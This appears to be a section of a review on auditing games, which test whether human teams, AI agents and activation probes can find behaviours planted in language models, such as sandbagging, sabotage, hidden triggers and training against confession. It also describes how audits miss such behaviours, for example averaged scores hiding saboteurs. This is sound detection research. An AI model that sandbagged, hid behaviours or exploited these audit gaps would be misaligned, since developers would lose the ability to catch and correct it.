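In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the game harder by adding innocent models. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. A team of three or four people searched five models, some of which sandbagged. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. They classified one model correctly, missed a sandbagger and flagged all three innocent models. In the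 second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than the two and a half that coin flips would average.

Training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement was weak evidence of sandbagging. A game with only sandbagging models would have hidden this problem, because a team could have found every planted behaviour by flagging every model.

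Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human team with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour into the model using either example conversations or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models in total. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right.

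The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had another model write many fragments of text for the target to continue outside the chat format. The target's training mattered at least as much as the agent's tools. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained on conversations and with the stronger method of discouraging confession. Both types had the same 14 behaviours.

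One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found it by chatting with the target model. When the agent could also have the target write the user's side of a conversation, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The target invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger.

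The agent's overall success fell to 30.9% when it could read summaries of Petri audits. It found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. The agent followed up ideas from the summaries and explored less on its own.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audits that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and included two innocent versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who normally works on these audits then classified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

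The transcripts contained evidence against the other two, and the judge had usually flagged it, but averaging the scores hid it. If ten of 2,000 transcripts score 10 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.04 points, and the models that were not saboteurs misbehaved enough in other ways to mask such a difference. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

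| Game | Searcher and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams with auditing tools | Three teams found the objective |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | Human team: transcripts, prompts, activations | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase two | Same team, now also training the models | 2 of 5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent: chat only | 35.5% of runs |
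| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent: chat and generated text fragments | 58.0% of runs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Automated audit alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs exposed |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Researcher reading the audit's transcripts | 5 of 5 models classified correctly |

These results aren't directly comparable, because Treutlein and colleagues' researcher knew he was looking for sabotage, while the agent in *AuditBench* had to work out what the behaviour was. Other tests fall in between. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the auditors knew that the model might favour something but not what, and a report counted only if it named what the model favoured, such as owls or Fanta. Results from searches for a named type of behaviour probably overstate how well the same searchers would do if they weren't told what to look for.

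### What 18 finds out of 20 would show

Suppose a search team finds 18 of 20 planted behaviours. The best estimate of its detection rate d is 90%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 99%. The lower end is the rate at which the team would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 18 or more, and the upper end is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of finding 18 or fewer.

If the prior probability of a hidden behaviour in a new model is 20% and the same team finds nothing, the probability falls to between 0.3% and 7% by the formula. This holds only if the team has the same access and time, and if the behaviour is of the same kind as the 20 planted ones. It must also have arisen in the same way, because the training method changed the results so much in *AuditBench*. At the 22.2% success rate for the hardest models, an empty search would lower the probability only from 20% to 16%.

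The 20 cases also have to be 20 different behaviours. A 35.5% success rate could mean that the agent has a 35.5% chance of finding each behaviour in a given run, so ten independent runs would find it 99% of the time. It could also mean that the agent always finds about a third of the behaviours and never finds the rest, so more runs would find nothing new. The *AuditBench* results lie between these extremes. With chat alone, the agent found concern for animal welfare in 94% of runs and excessive deference in 27%.

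Anyone reporting a detection rate should also report the false-alarm rate. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI models that check code and data, points out that an auditor can reach any detection rate by flagging more items. The study also found real defects in items that its designers had thought clean. Bloom's ordinary model, which really did promote itself, is a similar case. Someone therefore has to read the apparent false alarms before counting them as the searcher's mistakes.

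A search may also miss a behaviour because the model does not reliably show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 *AuditBench* models, built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed. The paper's search method worked on all seven, which gives a 95% interval of 59% to 100% for its success rate on behaviours strong enough to pass the check.

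### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Planted behaviours can be easier to find than natural ones because the training that plants them leaves traces. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal workings, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), simply asking models whether they held any surprising beliefs often revealed a planted false fact, because of quirks in the documents used to plant it.

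There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about it in writing, so it may be harder to catch than one that develops the habit by accident. Training can also damage a model in ways that make its behaviour harder to read. Wang and colleagues examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for deciding when to buy a car. On general chat, these models scored 86% as high as the original model, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's.

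Wang and colleagues looked at 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which plants the same quirks using different training methods. They used the logit lens, which shows which words a model would predict from its middle layers. It revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore do better on a natural one. Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the trained model's weights with those of the original, which preserves more of its ordinary abilities but somewhat weakens the planted behaviour.

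The detection rate for planted behaviours could overestimate or underestimate the rate for natural ones, by an unknown amount. A developer can reduce this risk by planting each behaviour in several ways and reporting the worst result as well as the average. They can also test the search on past failures that arose naturally, such as calculator hacking.

### Classifiers that read activations

A search can also use what happens inside the model. The simplest tool is a *linear probe*, a classifier that computes

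score = w · h + b,

where h is a vector of the model's activations, and the weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples. A probe might detect mode B despite its tidy reports, because the agent's activations may still reflect what it did.

A probe detects a new behaviour only if it moves the activations in a direction the probe already measures. Suppose that, in two dimensions, lying about facts shifts the activations by (2, 0), and a probe trained on such lies has weights (1, 0). A new behaviour that shifts them by (1.5, 2) raises the score by 1.5, so the probe may catch it. One that shifts them by (0, 3) doesn't change the score, although it moves the activations further. Training the probe on more lies about facts would not help it detect this last behaviour, because those lies shift the activations only in the first dimension.

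The sandbagging game gives some evidence on how well probes built for one type of behaviour detect another. Probes for general deception correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tasks, which reading its transcripts had not done. But they also falsely flagged models that had harmless oddities and were not sandbagging, and the researchers found it hard to choose a comparison set for calibrating the scores. Probes built specifically for sandbagging showed promise after the game, when the researchers already knew the answers.

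Other tools read activations without a fixed list of behaviours. In *AuditBench*, activation oracles, which describe activations in words, helped the agent find a hidden hostility to AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. But on harder models, those with the stronger training against confession, tools that used the model's internals lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

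The direct test of a probe is to leave out one whole type of behaviour at a time, train the probe on the others and check whether it detects the type left out. The number of types matters more than the number of labelled examples of each, as with held-out groups for a calibration map.
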